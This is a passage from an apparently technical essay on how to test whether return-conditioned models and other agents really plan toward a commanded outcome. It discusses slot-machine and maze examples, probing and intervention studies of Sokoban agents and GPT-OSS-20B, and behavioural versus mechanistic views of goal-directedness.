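An unreachable command often fails to distinguish the models. For example, all three are likely to go left when given a command of 10 in room A. The slot-machine game is more useful. Its largest payout is 5, so a command of 6 is unreachable. A planner that predicts averages takes a₂, because that action's average payout of 1 is closer to 6 than the other actions' averages of −2.5 and −5. A rule-based imitator trained on random play will probably take a₀, the only action that ever paid 5. An imitator of planners that sought the highest average was trained only on examples of a₂, so it also takes a₂, without needing to compare average payouts with the command.

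An agent's behaviour is no evidence of planning when nothing it does can affect the result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, where wandering at random is as good as any strategy. The same is true of an agent that has left the first room without the key, or one that will reach its goal whatever it does.

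A low command could mean an exact total or a minimum. The simulated Ant robot went on collecting reward at about the same rate after it had met its target, which counts against a plan to hit an exact total but not against a plan to earn at least that much. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a general difficulty, because it is also hard to tell whether a tennis player is trying to win or to win by a certain margin. Hindsight labels are exact totals, which favours the exact reading, but a researcher should settle what the command means before running the test.

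Obeying a low command doesn't prove planning either. Under a command of 1, the lookup table goes left and walks out of room B because the coin-tosser sometimes did. A harder test would remove every game that earned 1 from room A and add games that start in room B, some of which end with the player walking out. A planner could still add the 1 point for going left to the 0 for walking out. The table would have no entry for "A, 1", and a network trained on the same games might respond as it would to the nearest entry, "A, 2", and go right.

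A model can sometimes get around a blocked route without planning. Bloom's model turned when there was an obstacle ahead, which is enough to get around a small one. A blocked route distinguishes a planner from such a model only if the detour starts by leading away from the goal, in a layout unlike those in the training data. Even then, a planner can fail because its predictions are poor.

A choice between equally short routes gives the least evidence of planning, because anything else in the model can decide it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B two equally short routes to a goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which a planner could also do without taking a longer route. But in another layout with a useless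 key, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went toward the key, so something besides the distance to the goal was affecting its choices. A better test would make one route slightly longer and see whether the model's preference switches.

### Perfect examples without a planner

A model that imitates planners is the hardest to tell from one that plans. Copying good plans, even closely, can differ from planning, as an experiment on path-finding shows. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out the path from a start node to an end node, given both nodes and a list of connections between nodes. In one task, two chains of nodes leave the start and only one reaches the end. Every training example showed the correct path.

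Models trained to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, however many examples they had. During training, the model sees the correct path so far, and after the first step each node has only one onward connection. The model can therefore predict almost every step by following the connections, and it never learns to check where the end node is. Models that Huang and colleagues trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, even though they also wrote one token at a time at run time.

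In a simplified two-layer version of the successful model, the first layer attends to the end node and the second finds the node that leads to it. A larger transformer had similar attention patterns. The circuit works backward from the commanded goal, so it doesn't need to compute where the wrong chain leads. This should count as planning, so the premises about prediction and comparison should allow for a single computation that finds an action leading to the commanded outcome. Working backward from a commanded return is harder, because a model commanded to get 50 points isn't given their location.

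Training encourages the Decision Transformer to take the same shortcut, because once a recorded player has committed to a route, the earlier moves often reveal the next one. The shortcut isn't an absolute barrier, since the next-token models improved with more data and parameters on graphs that branch at every node, where following connections no longer works.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by conventional reinforcement learning. It has a critic but receives no commanded return, and it has no built-in model of the game or search procedure.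 They count the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

To find plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each small probe used only the 32 activations at that square's position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, and their predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Probes for "the action in *n* steps" did only slightly better than their baseline, so the agent seems to store a map of intended movements instead of a list of moves.

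The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is mostly examples. In several purpose-built levels, the decoded plan first routed a box down a corridor where the push was impossible or would make the level unsolvable, then switched to a longer route. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route, a new route formed in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, so missing a better route doesn't rule out planning.

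The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Normally the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added its vector for the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the range over three layers.

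| Route changed | Vectors from trained probes | Vectors from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of the same design. Its activations form channels, each with one number for every square. In some channels, a high number means a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from that square. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

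Erasing what 37 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of solved levels by 41.3%, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. Direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

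Each step slightly reduces the reward, so a shorter route is worth more, but the network usually prefers short routes only because they usually connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

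The agent predicts where boxes will go, rejects routes that fail, and follows the route that remains, which is good evidence that it plans toward target squares it can see. It does not seem to compare the returns of successful routes, and a model that had to match a commanded total would need to do more than this agent does.

Evidence about causes is also harder to obtain than evidence from probes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban player and the research question, but not the results. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. They did best on findings about what probes can decode and worse on findings from interventions, and they did not discover that the player searches from both ends.

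### A language model's map and plan

GPT-OSS-20B is closer to an outcome-conditioned model, because its prompt states the goal. Arghal and colleagues showed it entire grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and had it reason in text before each one-step move. They read its activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again just before it answered.

A probe with a hidden layer reconstructed the map, square by square, with 75% accuracy before the reasoning and 60% after it. On grids where this probe reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded map located the agent and the goal only to within about two squares on average, and it often missed walls.

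A second decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build later moves on earlier guesses:

| What the decoder got right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid toward the immediate choice. Some of the longer-range success could come from a rough idea of where the goal is, rather than from a plan. If the goal is far to the right, "right" five times is a fair guess.

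On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the grid decoded from the model. This supports the idea that the model often chooses sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map, though chance must account for part of the figure, because two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's map affects its actions by replacing activations with those from a prompt in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes read had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to editing the prompt. The study gives good evidence that the model represents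 the goal and some evidence that it anticipates moves, but it doesn't show a comparison or establish that these representations drive the choice.

### Goals that nobody put in the input

A model can also represent a goal that no one has stated. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models on recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or mention of the goals. A linear probe could still decode which location the agent was heading for, and its confidence increased as the agent moved.

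The model received no command, so this probe can't be reading a copy of one. The model must have inferred the recorded agent's goal from the moves so far, which helps it predict the next move. The model's representation of that goal is closer to a guess about another agent than to an aim of its own.

When the model acts, though, such a guess can steer it. Kobayashi and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a small matrix for each goal, which modified the activations at one layer. Switching these matrices on in sequence led the model through longer series of goals, in orders it had never seen, with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probe could decode the goal from the middle layers to the last. Because each matrix was trained to produce the right behaviour, this shows that the later layers can turn a signal for a goal into a long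 series of suitable moves, but not that they predict and compare outcomes on the way.

A Decision Transformer may contain two goals, one given in its command and one it infers from its own history. If a researcher finds a goal in the model's activations that differs from the command, it may be the inferred one, so the finding doesn't show that the model has formed its own plan.

### Is reliable success enough?

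Some researchers would say that requiring evidence of an internal comparison is too strict. In their view, a model that reaches the commanded outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles is pursuing that outcome, whatever happens inside it. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense" in nearly these terms and makes no claim about internal states. He argues that long, hard tasks involve repeated surprises, so only a system that keeps returning to its target can complete them.

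MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify a similar idea. They assume that the agent pursues a given goal with some random error, and choose the amount of error that best fits its actions. The score is how much better this model predicts those actions than uniform guessing does. With two possible moves, an agent that always takes the better one scores 1 bit per choice, one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.53, and one that picks either move with equal probability scores 0. Under a command of 4, the lookup table for the small game scores as high as a planner.

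People who take the behavioural view can accept that result, because the table does get 4 points whenever someone asks for 4. Their standard is not easy to meet, either. A Decision Transformer trained on HalfCheetah's medium data runs much the same way under most commands, so on this view it pursues speed, if anything, rather than the commanded return. Soares himself stresses that a system may pursue a different target from the one it was asked for.

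The other side wants to know what produces the success. Bush and colleagues take this side on planning, since they set out to test whether planning-like behaviour might come from learned heuristics. Arghal and colleagues take it on goals, arguing that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well while that is useful to it. Rajcic and Søgaard trace the disagreement to philosophy. Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, but on the view they associate with Donald Davidson, a reason must be among the causes of the action.

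Rajcic and Søgaard themselves reject both approaches as objective measures. Their argument against the internal approach is that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. The experiment shows that networks with the same goal need not share a recognizable pattern in their weights. It is less relevant to probes fitted to the activations of a single model, which in Sokoban were good enough to redirect the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention mice whose neurons track progress through a task without representing its goal, so failing to decode a goal is weak evidence that a system has none.

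The internal standard seems too strict as a definition of pursuing a goal, since it would exclude a system that works by rules even if it never fails. But the claim that a model "plans toward its input" is about how the model chooses, so reliable success can't establish it.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The dispute makes little practical difference within the range of tested situations. Even the world-model theorems apply to a competent agent whether or not it plans. The two views lead to different forecasts outside the tested range.

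A behavioural forecast assumes that the model will keep doing what it has done so far. The Sokoban agent solved 97.3% of new levels like those it was trained on, so such a forecast is good for more levels of that kind but poor for much larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent, which was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, on a zigzag level that can be made any size, and it failed once the board was wider than 15 squares. It failed because the numbers in the path channels faded as the plan grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain those numbers by 1.2, a fix nobody could have found from the agent's record of success, raised the limit to 25.

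For a return-conditioned model, the difference matters when a user enters a command unlike those in the data. If the model compares predicted outcomes with the command, it will choose sensibly as long as its predictions are accurate, and a researcher can forecast its mistakes by finding where its predictions are wrong. If it follows rules, its choice depends on which recorded games the command resembles. In the slot-machine game, a rule-following model given a command of 6 takes the action that loses 5 points on average.
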